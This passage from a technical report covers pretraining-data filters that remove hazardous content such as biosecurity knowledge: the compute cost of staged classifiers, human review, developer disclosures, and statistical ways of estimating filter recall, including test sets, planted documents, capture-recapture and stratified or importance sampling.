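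Reviewing in stages saves substantial computing when the classifier is large. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open models, notes that a developer can use a slower and better classifier to filter data offline than to check a live system, for example one with 27 billion parameters offline and one with 1 billion in production. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and that their own training took 8.32. At those rates, running a 27-billion-parameter classifier on their whole corpus would have taken about 95% as much computing as training their 6.9-billion-parameter model. Running it only on the 8.42% of documents that the word list flagged would have taken about 8% as much.

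### Dividing a fixed budget

A better first test costs more, which leaves less money for the second. Suppose the developer of the invented corpus has a total budget equal to the cost of running the expensive classifier on 40 million documents, a tenth of the corpus. The developer ranks all of the documents with a cheaper test, then runs the expensive classifier from the top of the ranking until the budget runs out. The table shows the bell-curve model's results for three possible first tests.

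| Cost of the first test, relative to the expensive classifier | Distance between average scores | Share of corpus reaching the classifier | Share of hazardous documents reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 2 standard deviations | 10% | 76% |
| 2% | 3 standard deviations | 8% | 94% |
| 8% | 3.5 standard deviations | 2% | 92% |

Spending a fifth of the budget on the first test is much better than spending nothing on it, but spending four-fifths is slightly worse, even though that produces the best first test of the three. The right split depends on how quickly accuracy improves with cost, so the developer has to measure a few candidate tests on labelled documents.

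An additional stage between two others reduces the total cost if

cost of the new stage < share of documents it clears × cost of the next stage

Adding a test that costs a tenth as much per document as the next stage lowers the total cost if the test clears more than 10% of the documents it receives. But each added stage can also miss hazardous documents. To reach 95% recall overall, two stages with equal recall need 97.5% each, and three need 98.3%.

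Lowering the first threshold sends more documents to the next stage, which uses more computing, while lowering the last threshold removes more harmless text. A developer with plenty of computing but little text to spare should therefore set a low threshold at the first stage and a higher one at the last.

The first stage also raises the prevalence of hazardous documents at the second. Of the 32.4 million documents that reach the classifier in the earlier example, 392,000 are hazardous, a prevalence of 1.2% compared with 0.1% in the corpus. The developer should use the 1.2% when converting the classifier's scores into probabilities. Using 0.1% would make the documents look far safer than they are and let too many hazardous ones through.

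### When people can read the flagged documents

At a minute per document, ten people working full time for a month can read about 96,000 documents, or 0.024% of the invented corpus. They could not read all of the hazardous documents in that time, even if no harmless ones were mixed in. At the same rate, one person would have needed nearly 290 working years to read each document that the word list flagged in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus before it was removed.

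After both stages of the invented filter, 1.97 million flagged documents remain, which would take one person about 16 working years to read. A large company could pay for that, but the benefit would be small. Like any last stage, human review can only restore harmless documents that were wrongly flagged. There are 1.6 million of these, or 0.4% of the corpus, and most developers could replace them more cheaply with other web pages. Reviewers would also miss some hazardous documents, and if they recognised 95% of those they read, overall recall would fall from 93% to 88%.

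Human review is more worthwhile for flagged documents that would be hard to replace. If one in fifty of the 1.97 million is a scientific paper, and a specialist needs ten minutes for each, reading them all would take a little over three working years, or a few months for a small team. Fine-tuning datasets are also small enough for people to review what a filter flags. If a filter flagged 2% of the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, reading them at about a minute each would take about 310 hours. On a full pretraining corpus, people are more useful for labelling examples and checking samples. Chen and colleagues read a sample of flagged documents and found that they matched the content the team wanted to remove, which is evidence of good precision but not of recall.

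### What other developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely do these calculations for a commercial model. In its model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, OpenAI reports filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content filters it had built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says it combines its Moderation API, a general service for detecting harmful content, with safety classifiers, but it does not say whether they run in series or in parallel.

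*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss roughly in half. If OpenAI dropped documents at random, this was equivalent to a filter with 50% recall and a 50% false-positive rate on those datasets. Random removal is crude, but it needs no classifier and reduces even the kinds of hazardous document that every classifier would miss.

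The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes another open-weight model, with 501 billion parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data. At that size, running a small classifier would take negligible compute compared with training, but the developers left filters for individual harms to future work.

In a 2025 summary of their work for the research group EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that no model provider that reported filtering for safety had described its methods, how much data it removed or the precise effect on capabilities. They attributed this to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. Chen and colleagues published a post the same month that supplied some of these details, describing the classifiers and their effect on trained models.

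Developers also have a safety reason to keep some details secret. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models but withheld the documents their filter had removed, even though these concerned only a harmless proxy. If the hazard were real, anyone who wanted to train the knowledge back into a model could use those documents to do it. A developer can still publish the share of documents that each stage flagged, the thresholds and the amount of computing used without revealing any of the removed text.

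## Estimating recall from test sets, planted documents and second detectors

Developers can't calculate a filter's recall because nobody knows how many hazardous documents the corpus contains. People who screen research papers for literature reviews have the same problem. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* points out that true recall stays uncertain until someone has screened every record.

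A developer can estimate recall by sampling the documents the filter kept, but at a prevalence of 0.1% or less that takes a lot of reading. It takes less work to run the filter on labelled examples, plant hazardous documents in the corpus, or compare the filter with another detector, but all three methods tend to make recall look higher than it is.

### Labelled test sets

To estimate recall from a test set, the developer runs the filter on documents that specialists have labelled hazardous and divides the number caught by the total. If the filter catches 190 out of 200, its estimated recall is 95%, plus or minus about three percentage points. With 2,000 documents, the margin falls to about one point. The margin covers only random sampling error, and the estimate applies to the corpus only if the test documents resemble the hazardous documents in it.

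O'Brien and colleagues measured their word list's 98% recall on 10,809 hazardous test documents: 2,444 scientific papers, 7,338 versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as articles, lecture transcripts or exams, and 1,027 web pages that a larger language model had labelled. About 90% of the set came from the same 2,444 papers, so it has far fewer independent examples than documents. Rewriting only partly addresses the team's concern that the same knowledge appears in other kinds of text, because a rewritten paper probably keeps most of the technical terms that the word list searches for. A forum post about the same method might not use them.

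The web pages were the only real examples from outside the scientific literature. The word list had selected all of them, so it could not miss any. It missed about 194 test documents whether or not the web pages were included.

Suppose recall is 98% on 90% of the hazardous documents in the invented corpus, and the other 10% take forms absent from the test set. Overall recall could then be anywhere from 88% to 98%, and the number of missed documents from about 7,000 to 47,000. Adding more test examples of the forms already covered would not narrow that range.

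A filter with high average recall can also handle one subject badly. *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* tested search filters for clinical trials on studies that 105 literature reviews had already included. The most sensitive filter found 1,422 of 1,456 trials, or 98%, and missed nothing in 86 of the reviews. One review accounted for 10 of its 34 misses. The paper calls the proportion found relative recall, because it covers only studies that reviewers already knew about. A study that is hard to find by any method will be missing from both the test set and the search results.

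Hard cases also disappear when researchers try to make the labels more reliable. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) collected unsafe web text with a rule that looked for curse words and blocklisted content, then had a language model judge each passage eight times and kept only those it called unsafe every time. This made sense for collecting passages that were unsafe beyond doubt, but in a recall test it would remove most borderline documents. If the runs are independent, a passage with an 80% chance of being called unsafe each time has only a 17% chance of being kept.

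The problem is worse when the filter's own classifier labels the test set. *DETER* used one classifier both to select training data and to define some of its test sets. It acknowledges that the two may share blind spots, so it also tested on outside collections. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a paper on image generators, similarly notes that one of its training sets contains 0% unsafe images only according to the classifier that built the set.

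### A test set that ranked the filters wrongly

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they generated some. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The ordinary version wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified these documents with an F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for the small fine-tuned model.

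The ranking did not hold on real data, where adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step undid the small model's reduction in hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the synthetic documents differ from real ones, and the definition of harm may be too nuanced to express in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples.

The test set had other weaknesses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the documents and also classified them most accurately, and a model may be unusually accurate on its own prose. Answers to exam questions also state their subject plainly, and the harmful and harmless documents answered questions from different tests, so a classifier could score well just by recognising the topic. Web pages that mix ordinary biology with hazardous material would be harder to classify.

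The gap between the two classifiers was also small, and it is impossible to tell from F1 alone which one caught more. A classifier with an F1 of 0.96 could have any recall from 92% to 100%, and one with an F1 of 0.94 could have any from 89% to 100%.

Testing the classifiers on real web pages would cost less than training models on the filtered data. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, someone would have to read about 200,000 randomly chosen pages to find 200 hazardous ones, which would take about 3,300 hours. Specialists could find examples much faster by following citations and reading lists, but the test set would then contain only what specialists know to look for.

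### Planting documents in the corpus

A developer can also add known hazardous documents to the raw corpus, run every step of the pipeline as usual, and count how many get through. This can expose faults that a test of the classifier alone would miss, such as a program that loses tables when it extracts text from web pages, or a batch of files that skipped the filter. The developer needs a private list of the planted documents to delete any that remain before training, and the filter must not have access to it.

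Routine cleaning will remove some of the planted documents before they reach the hazard filter. Suppose cleaning removes 400 out of 1,000 and the filter catches 570 of the other 600. The filter's recall is then 95%, and the two steps together keep 97% of the planted documents out of the training data. Both figures are worth reporting, since cleaning may treat real hazardous documents differently from planted ones.

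The main expense of using planted documents is finding or writing them, having specialists confirm that they are hazardous, and keeping the collection secure. Processing a few thousand extra documents costs almost nothing. With 1,000 planted documents, a measured recall of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. If the filter catches all of 300 planted documents, it could still plausibly miss 1% of similar text.

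The planted documents should vary in style, language and length, and in where the hazardous passage appears. Changing one feature at a time helps the developer see why the filter misses a passage. If the filter catches a passage in an English paper but misses it in a translation of that paper, the problem is language. Five styles, four languages and three lengths make 60 combinations, so 50 documents for each would come to 3,000. Fifty documents are enough to reveal a language in which the filter barely works, but too few to distinguish a recall of 93% from one of 97%.

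The average recall over all planted documents matches the recall on the corpus only if the planted documents have the same mixture of types as the hazardous documents in the corpus. Suppose the filter catches 98% of hazardous documents in English and 60% of those in other languages. If half of the planted documents are in English, the average is 79%. If 95% of the hazardous documents in the corpus are in English, the true recall is 96%. A developer rarely knows the real mixture, so the recall for each type is more useful than the average.

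Planted documents are usually too easy to catch, because people choose texts they recognise as hazardous, and the same features help a classifier. Keeping only the generated documents that a classifier flags makes this worse. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), researchers used language models without safeguards to rewrite 200 4chan posts that OpenAI's moderation classifier had labelled harmful. The same classifier rated 184 of the rewritten posts harmful, and the researchers used those to check that synthetic text gave similar results to real text.

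Dropping the other 16 was reasonable for that purpose, but in a planting test it could hide misses. If all 200 rewritten posts were still harmful, the moderation classifier's recall on them would be 92%, whereas its recall on the 184 it flagged is 100% by construction. The original 200 also excluded any harmful post that the classifier had missed.

To avoid this, specialists who did not build the filter should choose and confirm the planted documents without knowing how the filter scored them. They can include real documents from obscure sources, with the spelling mistakes and scanning errors that generated text lacks. But if they disguise the documents, the result will probably underestimate recall on ordinary text.

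### Comparing the filter with a second detector

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a tenth of a later catch carries the mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method, *capture–recapture*, also works for filters. The documents that the filter caught are the marked fish, and the hazardous documents that another detector, B, finds are the later catch:

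estimated recall = hazardous documents found by both ÷ hazardous documents found by B

estimated total = hazardous documents caught by the filter × hazardous documents found by B ÷ hazardous documents found by both

The invented corpus holds 400,000 hazardous documents, and the filter caught 380,000 of them, so its true recall is 95%. Suppose B finds 300,000 of the hazardous documents, and the filter caught 294,000 of those. The estimated recall is then 98%, and the estimated number of hazardous documents in the corpus is about 388,000.

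| | B finds | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter catches | 294,000 | 86,000 | 380,000 |
| Filter misses | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 300,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |

The developer cannot count the 14,000 documents that both detectors missed. Assuming that the detectors' errors are independent, the developer would estimate only about 1,800 from the other three counts. That is too low because B found 77% of the hazardous documents that the filter caught but only 30% of those that it missed. If B had found 75% of both groups, the overlap would have been 285,000 documents and the estimated recall exactly 95%.

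The size of the error is easiest to calculate in odds:

apparent odds of being caught = true odds × (B's recall among caught documents ÷ B's recall among missed documents)

The true odds are 95 to 5, or 19. B was 2.58 times as likely to find a document that the filter had caught as one it had missed, so the apparent odds are 49, which is a recall of 98%. A developer who observes 98% can run the formula backwards:

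| How many times as likely B is to find a document the filter caught | True recall |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 98% |
| 2 | 96% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 83% |

The developer cannot tell from the data which row applies, because that depends on the documents both detectors missed. If the developer built B specifically to find what the filter misses, the estimate of recall will instead be too low.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies the method to deaths in the Gaza conflict, states the assumptions of the two-list version. The population must stay the same between counts, every individual must have the same chance of capture, captures must be independent, and individuals must be identified correctly. A developer can keep the population fixed by running both detectors on the same copy of the corpus.

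To avoid misidentification, people have to confirm that the documents B flags are hazardous. The classifier that Minder and colleagues used was right about only 2.7% of the documents it rated severe, and it gave the same rating to safety data sheets, source code and spam. With a detector that imprecise, the overlap between unchecked flags would mostly measure how often both detectors flag the same harmless text. Reviewers only need to check a random sample of B's flags. If 10% are hazardous, they can find 1,000 hazardous documents by reading about 10,000, which takes 170 hours at a minute each and gives a margin of error of less than one percentage point. If 2.7% are hazardous, finding 1,000 would take about 620 hours.

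### Why detectors miss the same documents

Two detectors can miss the same documents even if neither was copied from the other, because some documents are harder for any detector to catch. Suppose 320,000 of the hazardous documents are easy, and the filter catches 99% of them while B finds 90%. The other 80,000 are hard, and the filter catches 79% of them while B finds 15%. Even if errors are independent within each group, the combined estimate of the filter's recall is 98.2%, when its true recall is 95%. Estimating recall separately for easy and hard documents would give the right answer, but the developer would have to know which were which. Sorting documents by language, length and source helps only as far as those features predict difficulty.

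Two language models are a particularly risky pair of detectors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often chose the same wrong answer, especially if they were accurate or related. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a yes-or-no decision about hazard, however, two wrong detectors always agree, so the relevant measure is how often both are wrong about the same document.

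*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that all of them failed on 1.6% of questions. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been right only half the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a smaller test of 46 science questions, in which GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed on the same six. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it, so a detector's confidence may not reveal shared errors. Both studies used exam questions rather than hazard classification, but the errors of detectors trained on the same labelled papers could well overlap even more.

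A later stage of the same filter is useless as the second detector. In O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline, the classifier scored only documents that the word list had flagged, so checking the word list against it would show an apparent recall of 100%. A better second detector would miss documents for different reasons than the filter does, for example one that finds documents by following citations from known hazardous papers, regardless of wording.

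### The record in literature screening

Researchers have used capture–recapture for decades to estimate how many studies a literature search missed. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, searched ten years of a diabetes journal for clinical trials, once through a medical database and once, independently, by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials, of which both searches had missed two (95% interval zero to six). The database search failed when an article was badly indexed, and the hand search failed through human error, so it was reasonable to assume independence, but they warn that a positive dependence between the searches would make the estimated total too low.

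*Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* reached a similar result for a surgery review with 40 articles, estimating that the search had missed three, again with an interval of zero to six. Neither study had a complete list of the relevant articles against which to check these low estimates.

The estimate can also depend on the statistical model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two literature reviews for which researchers compared a hand-picked model with one that a program selected. The two models' estimates of missing articles were 82 and 127 for one review, and 140 and 188 for the other. In the second review, the hand-picked model's 95% interval was 116 to 168. This interval did not account for uncertainty about which model to use, and the other model's estimate of 188 lay well outside it.

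Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested the method where the right answer was known. They used 94 screening datasets with every relevant document already labelled. Four different classifiers and a random sampler each proposed documents to a simulated reviewer, who had to decide when to stop. With several detectors, Chao's estimator uses the number of relevant documents that exactly one of them found, *f₁*, and the number that exactly two found, *f₂*:

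estimated number missed = f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If detectors working separately keep finding documents that no other detector has found, there are probably many more that none has found. In one example, the detectors found 92 relevant documents, 40 of which were found by only one detector and 33 by exactly two. The formula gives an estimate of 24 missed documents, for a total of 116 (95% interval 103 to 145), close to the true 120.

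Over 2,820 runs, estimated recall was usually too high. The reviewer stopped once it reached 95%, using either Chao's formula or a version based on regression. Half of the comparisons used the upper limit of the interval for the number of relevant documents instead of the best estimate.

| Estimate of the total | Average recall reached | Runs that reached 95% | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao, best estimate | 84% | 10% | 23% |
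| Regression, best estimate | 88% | 19% | 25% |
| Chao, upper limit | 96% | 70% | 40% |
| Regression, upper limit | 95% | 59% | 41% |

This optimism may come partly from the stopping rule, since a reviewer who stops as soon as the estimate reaches 95% will often stop when it happens to be too high. A developer who makes one estimate after the filter has run avoids that problem but would face worse conditions in other ways. The typical dataset held a few thousand documents, of which about 2% were relevant, and the random sampler could find some that the classifiers had missed. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would find very few.

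Using the upper limit is sensible, but it allows only for chance, not for documents that every detector misses. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses the same formula for a different purpose, treats the result as a minimum and notes that it covers only what the given sampling process could still find. A hazardous document that none of the detectors can recognise is never counted in *f₁* or *f₂*, so the estimate can look complete while such documents remain in the training data.

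## Estimating recall by sampling the data the filter keeps

A random sample of the retained data can include hazardous documents that every detector misses, because the sample doesn't depend on detector scores. Lawyers searching a company's files for evidence also take random samples of the files they leave unread. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define *elusion* as the share of those unread files that are relevant. For a filter, the *elusion rate* is the share of the retained data that is hazardous.

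### From a sample to an estimate of recall

Reviewers label a random sample of the retained documents, and the developer scales the result up:

missed documents = (hazardous documents in the sample ÷ documents labelled) × retained documents

recall = documents caught ÷ (documents caught + documents missed)

The filter in the invented corpus retains 379.64 million documents, of which 20,000 are hazardous, so its elusion rate is about 1 in 19,000. Suppose reviewers label 200,000 retained documents and find ten hazardous ones. This implies about 19,000 missed documents in the full retained set. Since the filter caught 380,000, the estimated recall is 95.2%. The 95% interval is wide because the sample contains only ten hazardous documents. It runs from about 9,000 to 35,000 missed documents, or a recall between 92% and 98%. Labeling the sample takes about 3,300 hours at a minute per document.

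The developer also has to estimate the number of hazardous documents caught, here 380,000, by labelling a sample of the 20.36 million flagged documents. This is much easier because one flagged document in 54 is hazardous. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 187 hazardous documents, enough to estimate the number caught to within 14%. That error would change the estimated recall by less than a percentage point.

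Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) that labels from the flagged set alone, however many there are, can't give a useful upper bound on how much a filter missed.

### What a sample with no hits can guarantee

With an elusion rate this low, most affordable samples contain no hazardous documents at all. If a share *p* of the retained data is hazardous, the chance that *n* random documents include none of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest elusion rate that the sample hasn't ruled out with 95% confidence:

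(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 3,000 labels without a hit, the developer can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is below 0.1%. But 0.1% of 379.64 million is about 380,000 documents, as many as the filter caught, so the developer can be confident only that recall is above about 50%.

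According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), many early legal reviews used an even smaller sample, 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. In the invented corpus, two percentage points would be 7.6 million documents, or 19 times the number of hazardous documents it contains.

To show that recall is at least 95%, the developer has to rule out more than 20,000 misses, or an elusion rate above 1 in 19,000. By the rule of three, that requires labeling about 57,000 kept documents, or 950 hours of reading, without finding a hazardous one. A filter with exactly 95% recall would average three hazardous documents in a sample of that size and pass only 5% of the time. But a filter with 99% recall would still fail 44% of the time.

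A developer can make good filters less likely to fail the test by labelling more documents and allowing a few hits. In each row of this table, a filter with exactly 95% recall has a 5% chance of passing.

| Hits allowed | Labels | Chance that a filter with 98% recall passes | Chance that a filter with 99% recall passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57,000 | 31% | 56% |
| 3 | 147,000 | 65% | 94% |
| 10 | 322,000 | 93% | over 99% |

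Reading a larger sample can reduce the amount of harmless text a filter has to remove. A filter needs a recall of about 99.8% to have a 90% chance of passing the test that allows no hits. In the bell-curve model of the worked example's filter, that recall requires flagging about 34% of harmless documents. With 98% recall, the filter flags about 11% of them and will usually pass the test that allows ten hits. The larger sample for that test would take more than 4,000 extra hours to read and save roughly 90 million harmless documents. Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern in legal review, where overshooting the recall target was a major source of cost and a larger sample almost always lowered the total cost.

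### Stratified sampling

A random sample consists mostly of documents with very low scores, where hits are rarest. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides the retained data into bands by score, samples each band separately and adds up the results:

missed documents = sum over the bands of (hits in the band ÷ labels in the band) × documents in the band

An inaccurate classifier makes this method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and each band is weighted by its actual size.

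The developer still has to divide the labels among the bands. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, compare giving each band labels in proportion to its size, giving all bands the same number, and using the allocation that minimises the expected error. The last of these gives each band a number of labels proportional to

documents in the band × √(hit rate × (1 − hit rate))

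Suppose 9.64 million retained documents scored just below the threshold and contain 15,000 of the 20,000 misses, while the other 370 million contain 5,000. With 50,000 labels, the three allocations give:

| Allocation | Labels in the upper band | Labels in the lower band | Standard error of the estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 1,300 | 48,700 | 12,300 |
| Equal | 25,000 | 25,000 | 8,900 |
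| Lowest expected error | 10,900 | 39,100 | 7,800 |

A simple random sample of 50,000 also has a standard error of about 12,300, so proportional allocation gives almost no improvement when hits are this rare. The best allocation still puts most labels in the lower band, which is so large that each hit there represents about 9,500 documents.

The gain depends on how unevenly the misses are spread. The next table uses the same two bands and the best allocation.

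| Share of the misses in the upper band | Times fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (evenly spread) | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 75% | 2.5 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 99.5% | 19 |

Stratifying the sample by score can save most of the labeling if hazard among the retained documents is heavy-tailed and the scores track it. It saves no labeling if the remaining misses are hazardous documents that the scorer fails to recognize and that are scattered evenly among the low-scoring ones. Stratifying also can't separate documents with tied scores, which form the largest band on the 0-to-5 scale because most web text scores 0.

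The developer doesn't know these shares in advance. Kumar and Raj suggest labelling a small pilot sample in each band and using its hit rates to allocate the remaining labels. They warn that a small pilot can give a poor allocation, while a large one uses up the labels on effectively equal allocation. Poor allocation from a small pilot is a severe problem for rare hazards. A pilot of 1,000 documents from the lower band would almost certainly contain no hits, and the formula would then give that band no further labels, even though it holds a quarter of the misses.

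*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) avoids this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary harmless document to every pilot. In the invented corpus, after pilots of 1,000 documents per band, that correction would allocate about 96% of the labels to the lower band, almost the same as proportional allocation.

### What stratification can't guarantee

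Suppose reviewers label 50,000 documents from the lower band and find nothing hazardous. By the rule of three, up to 3/50,000 of the band's 370 million documents could still be hazardous, or about 22,000 misses. Even if the developer also read all 9.64 million documents in the upper band and removed the 15,000 hazardous ones, the guaranteed recall would be only 94.7%. Guaranteeing 95% would take about 53,000 labels in the lower band, only slightly fewer than the 57,000 that a simple random sample requires.

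No other sampling design avoids this limit unless the developer makes assumptions about where the misses are. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit that can reliably rule out *m* misses among N₀ retained documents when there are none must label at least on the order of N₀/m retained documents. This holds even if the auditor chooses each document based on the previous labels and also labels every flagged document. In the invented corpus, N₀/m is about 19,000, so the rule of three requires three times that number.

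A developer who trusts the filter's scores can therefore stratify the sample by score to estimate recall more precisely, but this doesn't give a much stronger guarantee. If the sample contains many hazardous documents near the threshold and none at lower scores, an estimate of 97% recall depends on the assumption that few of the hazardous documents the filter missed have very low scores.

### Reporting recall under European law

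The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated content moderation but doesn't say how to measure it. Wei and colleagues used stratified sampling to interpret this requirement, and they argue that platforms should report precision and recall. To show why, they ran a filter built from ten keywords on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, even though it caught only a third of the toxic comments.

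After filtering, 4.1% of the remaining comments were toxic. Measuring that share to within 20% of its value gives a recall between 28.9% and 37.9%. When comments were grouped into bands by a trained language model's scores, the best stratified designs needed as few as half the labels that random sampling did. Bands with equal numbers of comments worked better than bands of equal width on the score scale. Allocating labels after a pilot sample worked better than splitting them equally among the bands, unless there were so many bands that the pilot wasted labels.

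Estimating a miss rate with the same precision takes far more labels when misses are rare. Wei and colleagues calculate that random sampling needs about 1,500 labels to measure a rate of 5.9% to within 20% of its value, and about 96,000 to do the same for a rate of 0.1%. At the invented filter's elusion rate of 1 in 19,000, the same formula gives 1.8 million labels, or 15 working years of reading. Wei and colleagues also found that adding more bands did not help when prevalence was low.

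They then estimated the recall of moderation for personal attacks in six Reddit communities. In each community, they labelled 400 visible comments, 50 from each of eight bands. Estimated recall ranged from 9.9% in a politics forum to 83.6% in a legal advice forum. They counted every removed comment as a real attack, so these estimates are upper limits.

The published intervals appear much too narrow. For the legal advice forum, the paper reports that 1.5% of visible comments were attacks, with a 95% interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. But 1.5% of 400 labels is six hits, and the same table lists about 5,000 labels as necessary for a precision of 20%. Even if all six hits came from one band, the usual formula would give a margin of about 1.1 percentage points, which puts recall between about 74% and 95%, compared with the reported 81% to 86%. A regulator who asked for such figures would also need to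 ask for the number of hits used to calculate them.

### Importance sampling and its weights

Stratification treats all documents in a band alike. In *importance sampling*, every document has its own chance of being in the sample, usually based on its score, and the developer corrects for the unequal chances with weights:

weight of a document = its chance of selection under random sampling ÷ its actual chance of selection

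If a document was ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be under uniform random sampling, the developer gives it a weight of 0.1. To estimate how many hazardous documents the filter missed, the developer adds up the weights of the sampled documents labeled hazardous, divides by the total number of documents labeled, and multiplies by the number of documents retained. This estimate is correct on average, provided every retained document had some chance of being drawn.

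Ideally, a retained document's chance of being sampled is proportional to the square root of its probability of being hazardous. *Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) gives this rule, which comes from earlier work on estimating F1. A document with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hazardous should be ten times as likely to be sampled as one with a 1 in 100,000 chance. In the bell-curve model of the worked example's filter, a developer who knew these probabilities exactly would need about 35% as many labels as with random sampling.

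Real scores only roughly approximate those probabilities, and low-scoring documents can receive very large weights. Suppose the developer draws 50,000 documents from the retained data. Documents just below the threshold are 100 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling, so each hit there stands for about 76 documents. Those with the lowest scores are a tenth as likely to be drawn, so each hit there stands for about 76,000. If reviewers find 200 hits near the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimate is 15,200 misses and a recall of 96%. One more hit among the lowest-scoring documents would raise the estimate to about 91,000 misses and lower the estimated recall to 81%.

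If 5,000 hazardous documents have very low scores, the sample will include one of them only about 6% of the time. In the other 94% of samples, the estimate leaves out all 5,000, and the developer can't tell from the data. When the sample does include one, the estimate of their number is far too high. These errors cancel over many repetitions, but not for a developer who runs the audit once.

A developer can cap the weights by drawing part of the sample uniformly at random. If half of the draws are uniform, every document is at least half as likely to enter the sample as it would be if all of them were, so no weight exceeds 2 and no hit represents more than about 15,000 documents. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) suggest a similar mixture in *Needle in a Haystack*, but so that a developer can reuse the labels to estimate other measures.

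### How much these methods saved in experiments

Marchant and Rubinstein show that the number of randomly sampled items that must be labelled to estimate recall to a given precision grows in inverse proportion to the prevalence of positives. Their method groups the unlabelled items into 256 bins by score and estimates the share of positives in each. After each batch is labelled, it revises those estimates and uses them to update each item's chance of selection for the next batch.

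The method was tested on seven datasets with known labels, with each test repeated 1,000 times. The tasks included matching product listings and detecting card fraud, and the most unbalanced dataset had one positive item for every 3,381 negatives. After 2,000 labels, the method's error in estimating F1 was the lowest or tied for lowest on six of the seven datasets. On one product-matching dataset, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling each had at least ten times the squared error of the importance-sampling methods. Where positives were common, the simple methods did about as well.

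Poms and colleagues worked with even fewer labels, estimating the F1 of image classifiers for categories that made up at most 0.1% of a dataset. Their method repeatedly uses the labels collected so far to convert classifier scores into better probabilities, then uses those probabilities to sample the next batch of images to label. It needed up to ten times fewer labels than competing approaches. With 100 labels chosen this way, the standard deviation of the F1 estimate could be as low as 0.07, not much higher than the 0.055 they found when measuring F1 on 50,000 randomly chosen images.

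Part of this saving came from ignoring most of the images. Nearly all the true examples of a rare category tend to score high, so the method first samples only from the top of the ranking and extends the range in later rounds. Poms and colleagues acknowledge that this can undersample the positives that the classifier missed, but they judge the resulting bias to be small compared with the reduction in random error. An audit of a filter for dangerous text is meant to find those low-scoring misses, so a developer who used the same shortcut could undersample them and overestimate recall.

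In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two methods by dividing the data into bands and using importance sampling within each. They measured how often classifiers made mistakes on six datasets. The figures below compare each design's squared error with that of random sampling. A value of 9 means the error was a ninth as large, so the design would need about a ninth as many labels for the same precision.

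| Dataset and number of labels | Error rate of the classifier | Stratified | Importance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.99% | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Company's own data, 500 | 0.44% | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 2.46% | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 18.88% | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10), 750 | 18.83% | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

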